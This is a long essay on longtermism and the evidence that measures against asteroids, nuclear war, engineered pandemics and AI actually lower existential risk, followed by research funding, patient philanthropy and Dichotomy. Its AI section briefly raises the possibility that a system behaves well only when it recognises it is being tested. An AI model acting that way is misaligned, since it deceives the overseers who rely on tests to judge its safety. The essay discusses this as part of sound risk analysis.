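Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* calls fanaticism one of the most plausible ways its argument might fail. They think that avoiding fanaticism may have consequences that are too hard to accept, for the reasons Beckstead and Thomas give. They also deny that the relevant probabilities are tiny. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They estimate that $1 billion spent carefully on reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe, which is at least ten times the risk of death on those trips.

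Greaves and MacAskill admit that a single donor's chance is much smaller. Someone who gives $10,000 towards that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in ten billion. (They mention a $10 billion programme here, but their result matches the earlier figure of $1 billion.) Hardly any everyday precaution depends on a chance so small. Even wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and we may have other reasons for putting it on. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the worry about fanaticism doesn't defeat their argument, because they trust our intuitions about society's choices more than our intuitions about very low probabilities.

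The table applies the same comparison to other programmes, using their supporters' estimates. Shulman and Thornley's figure is for catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and the others are for extinction or something as bad.

| Programme | Total cost | Chance that it averts a catastrophe | Share of that chance for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's package | $400 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 billion |
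| Work on artificial intelligence | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Stronger health systems | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 55 trillion |
| Remaining asteroid search | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 36 quadrillion |

The appeal to society's choices works for only some programmes. Most people would agree that a one in a thousand chance of saving billions of lives is worth taking seriously. But even with its full budget, the asteroid search is far less likely to succeed than a seat belt is to save a driver's life on a one-mile trip, so the long-term case for the search does require us to act on a minute probability.

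Donors to programmes near the top of the table would be wrong to ignore their own small shares of the chance of success. Suppose 100,000 people could each give $10,000 to the work on artificial intelligence, and each decides that her share of the chance, one in ten billion, is too small to matter. Nobody gives, and society loses a one in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, even though all of them may have thought that chance worth $1 billion. A donor can instead ask whether the whole programme is worth funding and whether her money would help to complete it. If the others were never going to give, she can't claim a share of what they would have achieved together.

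But society's chance of success depends on Greaves and MacAskill's guess that spending $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes from artificial intelligence. If it would prevent only one in 10,000, the chance falls to one in ten million, about the risk of dying on a 50-mile drive.

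## What the record shows about lowering large risks

The natural way to judge how likely any of these programmes is to succeed is to look at how well past efforts worked. This is unusually hard for existential risk because no existential catastrophe has ever happened, and if one had, there might be nobody left to study it. Nobody can therefore compare the number of catastrophes before and after a treaty or a research programme.

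Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that we have reduced a risk. Suppose a programme either halves a risk of 1% per century or does nothing, and we think the two equally likely. Humanity has a 99.5% chance of getting through the century if the programme works and a 99% chance if it doesn't. After a century without a catastrophe, we should raise our confidence that the programme works from 50% to about 50.1%.

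Anyone who claims that a measure lowers existential risk has to argue from something observable, such as a count of asteroids, the number of nuclear warheads or the opinions of experts. The claim is only as good as the reasoning that connects this observation to existential catastrophe. That reasoning is mostly physics for asteroids, but for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence it depends on predictions about how people will behave.

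### Asteroids

In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for all asteroids larger than one kilometre, the size at which an impact could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or roughly 20% of the total, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 and estimates that about 50 remain, which would mean astronomers have found about 95%.

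The true share is uncertain because nobody knows the exact total. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of the asteroid population, puts the total at 830, give or take 60, which is fewer than NASA has already counted. Morbidelli, Delbo and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased albedo distribution for Near Earth Objects*, put it at about 1,000, which would lower the share to 87%. By any of these estimates, the search is nearly complete. Spacewatch, an asteroid survey at the University of Arizona, reports that none of the large asteroids found so far is a current threat.

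Morbidelli and colleagues estimate that a kilometre-sized body hits the Earth about once every 750,000 years, or a 1 in 7,500 chance per century. If astronomers have found 95% of these bodies and none of them will hit us this century, the remaining chance is about 1 in 150,000. But most of this drop comes from learning that the catalogued asteroids will miss us, which they would have done even if nobody had looked.

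NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft flew head-on into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. In *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023) found that the impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes, with a margin of error of one minute. They reached the same figure by two methods, one using only the dips in brightness when either body passes through the other's shadow, and one that also used radar. Astronomers have since refined the figure to 33.24 minutes, according to *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026).

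The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about seven minutes. The rest of the change came from rock that the impact threw off, which pushed the asteroid much as exhaust pushes a rocket. In simulations run before the test, the change could exceed 40 minutes, depending on what Dimorphos was made of. DART showed that this kind of impact can move an asteroid, but the size of the push will vary from one asteroid to another.

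The test is much weaker evidence about the asteroids that could end civilisation. According to NASA, a later study led by Rahil Makadia found that the impact also changed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by 0.15 seconds. Didymos is about 800 metres wide, so this suggests what DART could do to an asteroid nearly a kilometre across. After ten years, the pair would reach a given point about 0.7 seconds earlier or later than without the impact. The Earth takes about three and a half minutes to move the length of its own radius. By this rough calculation, one such spacecraft would need some 3,000 years' notice to turn a direct hit into a miss. For a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos, with about a hundredth of the mass, 25 or 30 years would be enough. A ten-kilometre asteroid would be some 2,000 times heavier than Didymos. Larger spacecraft or nuclear explosives could push much harder,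 but nobody has tried them.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in late 2026 to see what DART had done. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), the impact flattened one side of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid and left it tumbling. Hera also found hundreds of boulders orbiting the two bodies, which surprised its team. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) explains that researchers still need to measure the mass of Dimorphos to work out how other asteroids would respond to an impact.

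Most of the remaining work concerns smaller asteroids. The Washington Times (2026) reported a NASA official's estimate that about 25,000 asteroids wider than 140 metres orbit near the Earth and that NASA has located about 40% of them. It also reported that we currently have no way to deflect one. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* reports that almost 2,000 have some chance of hitting us in the next hundred years, most of them very small. Finding smaller asteroids could save a city but would hardly change the risk of extinction.

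There is little sign that the DART test made anyone less safe. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) traced boulders that the impact threw clear of both asteroids and found that the ejection alone would not bring any of them near the Earth, though their orbits may change over long periods. NASA says that DART could not have put Didymos on course for the Earth.

The more serious worry, which Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro raised in 1994, is that somebody might use deflection technology as a weapon. If we ignore the pull of gravity, about a hundred asteroids come within ten Earth radii for every one that hits the Earth, so anyone able to move asteroids would have far more chances to cause an impact than to prevent one. With present technology the danger seems slight. An attacker would need an asteroid that was going to pass very close anyway, and would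 then have to wait years while astronomers watched its new orbit. Nearly everyone who could do this would already have faster weapons. But better technology would make such misuse easier, which is what worries Ord.

### Nuclear war

The nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and have about 12,000 now. Most of the cuts were American and Russian, and they are well documented because treaties allowed each side to inspect much of what the other was doing. Their effect on the risk is harder to judge. The chance of a war depends mainly on what leaders do in a crisis, and a few hundred warheads could still kill tens of millions of people. But even if the cuts didn't make war less likely, they may have made extinction less likely. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, and a war with fewer warheads would probably burn fewer cities.

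Arms control has sometimes pushed competition in a new direction. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides went on to fit several warheads to a single missile, and the world's stockpile kept growing for another 14 years. They had begun developing these missiles before the agreement, so the agreement was at most part of the cause. Some strategists also fear that very small arsenals would tempt an enemy to strike first, in the hope of destroying them all.

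The gains may not last either. New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no provision for another extension.

We can't tell from the long peace since 1945 how much any of this helped. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe had been 1% a year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of getting this far without one. If it had been 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 92%, so getting this far would not be surprising in either case.

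Some researchers have therefore turned to forecasts. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The researchers asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045, and how much six policies would lower that chance. Both groups preferred the same two policies: a secure network for leaders of nuclear states to talk during a crisis, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state would look for ways its weapons might go off by accident or mistake. The table gives the median answers.

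| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Reduction from the crisis network | 25% | 15% |
| Reduction from failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Reduction from all six policies | 50% | 42% |
| Chance that states set up the network | 15% | 10% |
| The same, after $500 million of funding | 25% | 18% |
| Chance that states carry out the reviews | 15% | 7% |
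| The same, after $500 million of funding | 30% | 10% |

The reductions are fractions of the existing risk. If the experts are right, the network would lower that risk by 1.25 percentage points, and the $500 million makes the network ten points more likely, so the expected reduction is about 0.125 points. On the superforecasters' figures it is 0.012 points, about a tenth as much. For the reviews, the expected reduction is 0.15 points on the experts' figures and 0.003 on the superforecasters', a fiftyfold difference. Multiplying medians is crude, since there may be no participant who holds this combination of views. In a pilot study of nuclear forecasting, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that disagreement among forecasters gives some sense of how uncertain a forecast is. By that measure these effects are very uncertain, although both groups expect them to be positive.

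Nobody can yet check the forecasts against events. According to Williams and colleagues, 79 security experts asked in 2005 gave a median chance of 20% that a nuclear attack would take place within ten years. No attack took place, but their estimate implied an 80% chance of that outcome. Superforecasters have been accurate on other questions, but most of those had answers within a year or two.

A catastrophe that kills ten million people is also far from extinction. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%, which implies that about one such war in fifty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If we apply that ratio to the forecasts, spending $500 million on the crisis network lowers existential risk by about 1 in 40,000 on the experts' figures and 1 in 400,000 on the superforecasters'. Both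 results overstate the reduction, because many of the catastrophes in the survey would be much smaller than a full-scale war.

### Engineered pandemics

The Biological Weapons Convention bans governments from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, and nearly every country is now a member. But it gives nobody the power to inspect laboratories, and in 2020 its organisation's annual budget was only $1.4 million.

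The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Anyone who judged the treaty by its membership in the 1980s would have thought the world was becoming safer, while the largest biological weapons programme in history was growing.

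It is uncertain whether the treaty contributed to this. A government gains more from a secret weapon if its rivals have given theirs up. But Soviet leaders apparently doubted that the Americans had really stopped, and they might have built the same laboratories without any treaty. The treaty also did not cause the end of the American programme, which President Nixon announced in 1969, before the treaty was signed. Its main benefit may be that no government now openly claims to have biological weapons, which makes it harder to recruit scientists or to test the weapons and threaten to use them. But armies may also avoid these weapons because they are hard to control.

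Even warnings can backfire, because they can also reach people who want to cause harm. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make. The group never produced a working biological weapon.

The most detailed recent estimates of what safeguards could achieve come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a study published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, under various assumptions about artificial intelligence.

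| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables this, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving forbidden help, together with a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. In the influenza case, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, nearly nine-tenths of that increase. The 0.4% applies only to that case, so we can't compare it with the 1.5% for the virologists' test.

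Most of the participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help, overestimating how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One randomly chosen group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. In fact 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6%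 of the internet group did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models have improved since, so the result may be out of date.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, using a slightly broader definition that included economic damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of participants said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

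The 0.3% is surprising because experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so when Parry and colleagues began their survey, yet their participants also answered 0.3%. The panels were different, so this isn't a contradiction, but people's answers about a hypothetical case may be a poor guide to what they will believe when it happens. The estimate for safeguards may be unreliable for the same reason, since it is also about a hypothetical case.

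An epidemic on this scale would kill about one person in 80,000, so estimating its effect on extinction risk requires a further assumption. If there is one existential catastrophe for every 10,000 pandemics, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, then lowering the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points lowers existential risk by about one in 1.2 million each year. This estimate is no more reliable than their ratio, which is admittedly arbitrary.

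### Artificial intelligence

Researchers can run far more experiments on artificial intelligence than on wars or pandemics. A developer can count how often a system behaves harmfully in a test, change the training and count again. Such tests show that safety methods alter behaviour, sometimes a great deal, but a system might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Present methods evidently reduce bad behaviour without eliminating it, since developers in 2026 were still finding serious failures in systems that had been through safety training. The catastrophe that worries Ord would involve much more capable systems, and nobody knows how well present methods will work on them.

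The Active Site trial was a randomised experiment that measured how much AI helps novices. The organisers had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models, so the trial could show whether there was a danger, but not how well safeguards would reduce it.

Several leading AI companies have promised in writing to strengthen their protections, or to stop, if their systems become too dangerous. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published such a promise, but the company can later rewrite it, and by 2026 competition had led some to weaken theirs. In 2026 developers also interrupted training and held back models for safety reasons, which is good evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Whether these pauses lowered existential risk depends on what the developers fixed in the meantime and what their rivals did, because a pause merely delays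 the danger if everyone then carries on as before.

Critics make the more serious charge that people worried about AI have made it more dangerous. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as one of their reasons for starting the companies. Both companies then built some of the most capable systems in the world, and their success attracted money and competitors. Safety research may also have contributed. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training systems on human judgements, partly to make them do what people want. The technique later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell, and ChatGPT's release in 2022 set off a rush of investment.

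Defenders reply that large technology companies were already investing heavily and would have built similar systems soon afterwards. They say that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders, where they can study dangerous systems early and set standards for others. After the first written safety policies appeared, several other companies adopted their own.

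The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the cautious companies, and both effects could be real. Suppose the risk would have been 10% without them. Their safety methods cut it by a tenth, to 9%, but the faster race leaves everyone less time to prepare and raises that 9% by a fifth, to 10.8%. The companies would then have made the world more dangerous, even though their research worked. If the race raised the risk by only a twentieth, the risk would be 9.45%, and the companies would have reduced it overall. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to choose between these cases.

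The reply may also limit the credit a cautious company can claim for safety. If rivals would have made the same advances within months, the company did little to speed up the race, but its own research may also have brought safety methods forward by only a few months. Its defenders need to show that it made more difference to safety than to speed. Rivals copied its safety policies, which is some evidence of this, but they could weaken those policies again.

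### The best evidence and the largest risks

We can use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years to roughly compare the size of each danger with the evidence that we can reduce it. The table lists the dangers from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Danger | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe | Evidence that measures work | Possible backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million | a nearly complete catalogue and a measured deflection | someone uses deflection as a weapon |
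| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | inspected cuts in warheads, expert forecasts | limits on launchers encourage more warheads per missile |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | expert forecasts, a treaty without inspections | a secret programme gains from others' restraint |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | tests on present systems, some pauses | cautious developers speed up the race |

Pandemics rank above AI because we understand how diseases spread, and because screening DNA orders would block a known route to a weapon. That order is debatable, since AI developers have much more experimental data. In either order, the evidence is strongest for measures against the smallest risk, asteroids, which on Ord's figures are 100,000 times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

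This pattern arises because we created the dangers that might be large only recently, and they have left no record comparable to the craters that show how often asteroids hit the Earth. Our species has survived asteroids for so long that the danger from them can't be very large.

For the same reason, we have little evidence about how large the newer dangers are. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence is an informed judgement, and so is the view that some safety research helps. It would be inconsistent to accept the estimate because experts believe it but dismiss the view about research because nobody has measured the effect. A person who trusts only measurement has reason to doubt both, and should think the largest risks in the table might be much smaller than listed.

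If we accept Ord's figures, a weakly supported measure against a large risk can still be worth more than a proven one against a small risk. Removing all risk from asteroids would lower existential risk by one in a million. A programme that cut the risk from AI by a hundredth of its level would lower it by one in a thousand. Even with Schwitzgebel's odds, a 50.1% chance of doing this and a 49.9% chance of doing equal harm, the programme would lower existential risk by two in a million on average. But if the odds were reversed, it would raise the risk by the same amount, and the evidence about the race between AI companies is far too weak to settle such a small difference.

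It makes sense, then, to look for measures against the larger dangers that are unlikely to make things worse. The crisis network is a good candidate. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. A better line seems unlikely to start a war, except perhaps through a forged message. Screening DNA orders also seems unlikely to do much harm, since it would mostly inconvenience legitimate buyers. We have only forecasts of how much these measures would achieve, but even on the superforecasters' lower figures, and with Ord's ratio for nuclear war, spending $500 million on the network would lower existential risk by more than twice as much as removing every dangerous asteroid. Governments may not cooperate, though, and the superforecasters gave the network an 18% chance of being set up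 even with that money.

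## What to do for future generations if the risk cannot be lowered

The crisis network and the screening of DNA orders seem worth funding, but only forecasts support them, and governments may never adopt either. If the sceptics are right that no known measure lowers existential risk enough to do more good than bednets, extinction would still be the greatest loss we face, but we could no longer say that working against it was the best contribution anyone could make. What someone who cares about future generations should do instead depends partly on why the known measures fail. There may be no way to prevent vacuum decay. For engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, most sceptics claim only that we can't tell which measures help, and research sometimes resolves that kind of uncertainty.

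### Paying for the search

The Future of Humanity Institute described an underground refuge with supplies for a decade, but thought that more targeted ideas would probably do much more good per dollar than the refuge. It also thought that researchers could develop further ideas, and it called research into existential risk and its countermeasures "a strong candidate" for the most cost-effective way to reduce the risk.

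Greaves and MacAskill argue for research in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They suppose that no direct measure now beats the best short-term charity, but that with enough further information at least one very probably would. Research could then do far more good than the charity, because it would improve all later spending on the future by governments and philanthropists.

If they are right, the premise that we can reduce existential risk is true after all, because a study with a real chance of leading to a lower risk already lowers it in expectation.

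To see when research is worth its price, let *q* be the chance that it finds a measure that works, and *a* the chance that somebody then pays for the measure. Let *G* be the number of lives the measure would save, *C* the number its budget would otherwise save through bednets, and *R* the number the research budget would save in the same way. The research is worth funding if

*q* × *a* × (*G* − *C*) > *R*.

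Suppose $50 million of research has a 2% chance of finding a measure that costs $1 billion and lowers existential risk by one in 100,000. If the research finds one, there is a 30% chance that somebody funds it, so the research has a 0.6% chance of leading to a funded measure. Spending the $50 million on bednets instead would save 12,500 lives, and spending the $1 billion on them would save 250,000. The table gives future lives full weight.

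| Expected future lives (*N*) | Lives the measure would save | Expected gain from the research | Chance of success needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹⁰ | 500,000 | 1,500 lives | 1 in 20 |
| 10¹² | 10 million | 58,500 lives | 1 in 780 |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 billion | 600 million lives | 1 in 8 million |

The first row uses the *N* of Thorstad's pessimist, who expects a 20% risk in every century. With that *N*, a successful search would find something only twice as good as bednets, so the search has to be fairly likely to succeed to be worthwhile. In the last row, almost any search would be worthwhile.

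Research can also be valuable when all the options look worthless. The donor described earlier is choosing among ten programmes. One would lower the risk by one in a thousand, another would raise it by as much, and the rest would do nothing. Choosing at random would leave the risk unchanged on average. If a study had a 50% chance of leading her to the good programme and a 10% chance of leading her to the harmful one, acting on its results would lower the risk by one in 2,500 on average.

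All of this assumes that somebody acts on the findings. If *a* is zero, so is the gain, however good the research. Greaves and MacAskill make their argument conditional on later governments or philanthropists taking notice, and the nuclear forecasts give some reason to doubt that governments will. Superforecasters already expected the crisis network to help, but they doubted that governments would set it up. Further evidence that the network works might not make that much more likely, because rival governments would have to agree to it. Research has better prospects when a single foundation could pay for the measures it identifies.

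The other objection is that research can uncover new dangers as well as remedies. In the example above, the research lowers the risk by 0.6% of one in 100,000. If there were also a 1% chance that somebody would learn from it how to build a weapon that raised the risk by one in 100,000, the research would do more harm than good. A larger *N* would make the expected harm greater. This is a strong objection to collecting dangerous viruses or publishing ways to make them spread. It has much less force against studies of how often laboratories leak or whether governments keep their treaties, because nobody learns how to build a weapon from those. A donor can choose to fund such studies.

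### Saving the money, or spending it on people

A donor who sees nothing worth funding today can also wait. The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known defender of this approach, which its supporters call patient philanthropy. He helped design the Patient Philanthropy Fund, whose founders hoped to raise $100 million (Inside Philanthropy 2021). Trammell expected the fund to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other people's giving. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a national government fund that would pay out whenever there was an action that would help the far future enough. They admit that a later government might misuse the money, and suggest writing the fund's purpose into the constitution.

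Much of the appeal of saving comes from investment returns. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $130 million in a century. But the cost of reducing the risk may also rise as people use up the cheap opportunities, and the fund may be lost to theft, war or government seizure. Suppose the chance of losing it is 2% a year. If the cost of a given reduction in risk rises by 2% a year, a donor who waits a century can expect to buy about 2.4 times as much risk reduction as she could today. If the cost rises by 4% a year, she can expect to buy only about a third as much. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an essay that defends saving, concedes that we have no simple model or empirical finding for how this cost changes over time.

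Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, worked out how people should spread their spending. He starts with somebody who alone decides how to spend a fixed budget. The best share of the remaining money to spend each year is

(*rγ* − *r* + *δ*) / *γ*,

where *r* is the rate of return, *δ* is the rate at which the spender discounts later benefits, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. If *r* is 5% and *γ* is 2, somebody who discounts at 5% a year should spend 5% of the fund annually, and somebody who doesn't discount at all should spend 2.5%. Even a perfectly patient donor should allow for the chance that nobody will be left to help. A 20% risk of extinction per century comes to about 0.22% a year, which raises her share only to 2.6%. If *γ* is below 1 and she doesn't discount, the formula has no sensible answer, because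 it would always be better to wait a little longer.

Trammell then adds a second, less patient donor who supports the same cause. In the simplest outcome, the impatient donor pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later. So a patient donor may be right to spend nothing for years when impatient people already fund her cause. The model covers shared goods in general and doesn't include a period of unusually high risk. If most existential risk falls in the next few decades, money spent a century from now will come too late to reduce most of it.

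80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* raises that worry and its opposite, that future people may be so rich that a gift does them little good. Greaves and Tarsney accept such worries as reasons to save less, but not to save nothing. They think that while hardly anyone invests for such long periods, more saving would probably be an improvement, even if the fund ended up helping the poor of a later century.

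Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines that a donor gives poor people $10 billion in cash today and they invest it at 7% a year. After a century they or their heirs would have about $8.7 trillion, as much as the donor could have saved for them. This is a good objection to holding back money meant for the poor, but it doesn't apply to a donor who is waiting for a way to prevent extinction, because there is no one yet to whom she could give the money for that purpose.

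Believing that later generations will have better opportunities doesn't commit anyone to buying shares. Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *“Patient vs urgent longtermism” has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, criticises people who infer the second from the first. Training a young scientist is also an investment, and she may train others. Greaves and Tarsney consider several ways of building general capacity, including better education, wiser institutions and more professional forecasters. Governments and charities already spend heavily on most of these because they have obvious benefits now, so a further donation may achieve little. Greaves and Tarsney regard long-range forecasting as an exception because few people fund it. It is also a natural choice for a donor whose main problem is that she can't tell what works.

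### Improving the future without making it more likely

So far the aim has still been to lower the risk eventually. But a future can go better or worse even if its probability stays the same. When Δp is zero, MacAskill and Assadi's formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* reduces to

P × (K₁ − K₀),

the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe multiplied by the improvement in what follows. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a new law would make the resulting future 1% better at all later times, the law gains 0.8% of that future's value. Lowering the risk by 0.8 percentage points would gain the same amount.

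The value of improving the future depends on how long the future lasts. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the whole future is worth about four centuries like this one, so making it 1% better gains only about four years' worth of value. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the same improvement gains about ten centuries' worth. People who turn to this work because the risk is high and nobody can lower it can therefore expect modest results.

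Under Bostrom's rule, maxipok, people should ignore such improvements. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this would be sound only if a claim they call Dichotomy were true. According to Dichotomy, nearly every future we might get is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do could produce one in between. Saving humanity would then secure nearly all the value and leave little to improve. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He has also suggested that many civilisations that start out well enough would gradually approach the best possible path.

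### Whether the future is all or nothing

MacAskill and Assadi compare Bostrom's suggestion to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it go. They doubt that morality attracts people in this way. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind.

A more careful version of the argument relies on wealth. A rich person soon runs out of useful things to buy for herself, but there is no end to the good she could do for others. If our descendants become unimaginably rich, even those who care only slightly about morality might spend nearly everything on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the wish to live for as long as possible or to own more than everyone else. People might also be wrong about what is good and could, for example, fill the galaxy with temples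 to a god who doesn't exist.

One could also defend Dichotomy by putting a ceiling on how good the future can be. If a hundred billion people were living happily on a restored Earth, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that this world is already close to the ceiling. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, and filling them all with misery would be vastly worse than filling one. If a single happy world is nearly as good as things can get, then a chance of more than about one in 10²² of misery on that full scale would make humanity's survival bad on average, and this defence of maxipok would recommend extinction.

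I think the best case for Dichotomy rests on differences between good things rather than on limits to them. The best use of matter and energy may produce thousands of times more value than any ordinary use, in which case a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison, even if its citizens were content. MacAskill and Assadi take this argument seriously but end up agnostic. In its favour, Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, our senses of light, sound and weight respond less and less to each increase in the stimulus, and most of us would probably choose ten years as good as the best moments of our lives over a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best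 possible experience.

Even if this claim is true, MacAskill and Assadi argue that Dichotomy doesn't follow, because different groups may divide the future's resources. Suppose people who pursue the best uses control 30% of those resources, and all other uses are worth a thousandth as much. The future then has about 30% of its greatest possible value, which is neither nearly worthless nor nearly perfect. If humanity's chance of survival is 80%, raising that group's share by one percentage point gains about 0.8% of the greatest possible value, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains only 0.3%.

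A defender could answer that the division may not last. If a single power eventually controls everything, the best uses may get either all the resources or practically none, and the second outcome would count as an existential catastrophe. Who wins would then matter enormously, but trying to affect that would itself be a way of reducing existential risk. This is a good reply, but it depends on one power winning and being single-minded, and even a dictator might put a third of his wealth to good use.

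MacAskill and Assadi also point out that someone who is unsure about Dichotomy should usually act as if it were false. If she thinks Dichotomy is 90% likely, there is still a 10% chance that a law that seems to improve the future by 1% really does so, and the law's expected value is a tenth of what it would be if Dichotomy were false. This reasoning would fail if the best futures were far better on the views that support Dichotomy than on the others. They reply that nobody has a reliable way to compare value across moral theories, and that some methods would make every decision depend on the most extravagant theory.

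### Choices that might last

An improvement matters on this scale only if it lasts. Sceptics could argue that only extinction has effects that never fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that this would not justify maxipok, which also requires preventing permanent tyrannies. It would support a narrower rule, to keep some civilisation of human origin going. Under that rule, it would be no disaster if machines wiped us out and continued civilisation without us.

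MacAskill and Assadi think we are at least as likely to establish some permanent arrangement this century as to die out. Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any mental work a person can) might make this possible. A government could have such an AI enforce a constitution, and the AI could keep exact copies of itself in many places and restore any copy whose goals had drifted. The distances between stars might also make an arrangement permanent. If another star system is very hard to conquer, whoever settles it first may keep it for good.

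Earlier events could then matter too. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and the technology might arrive in time to make his rule permanent. MacAskill and Assadi therefore suggest two kinds of work. One is to delay irreversible decisions, for instance by requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically or by temporarily banning claims to territory in space. The other is to improve those decisions by spreading power so that no single country or company dominates, encouraging wide moral debate, and making sure that humble people with moral motives design any institutions that may become permanent.

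The case for this work needs its own premise about means, namely that some action we can take now would make the surviving future better on balance. MacAskill and Assadi do not estimate how much any of their proposals would achieve or cost, so the evidence for this premise is weaker than the evidence that asteroid surveys work. Here too, it can be unclear whether an action would do more good than harm. A treaty that governments must renew gives them a chance to drop a bad rule, but also to drop one that protects the weak. A ban on claiming territory in space might leave the best territory to whoever breaks the ban.

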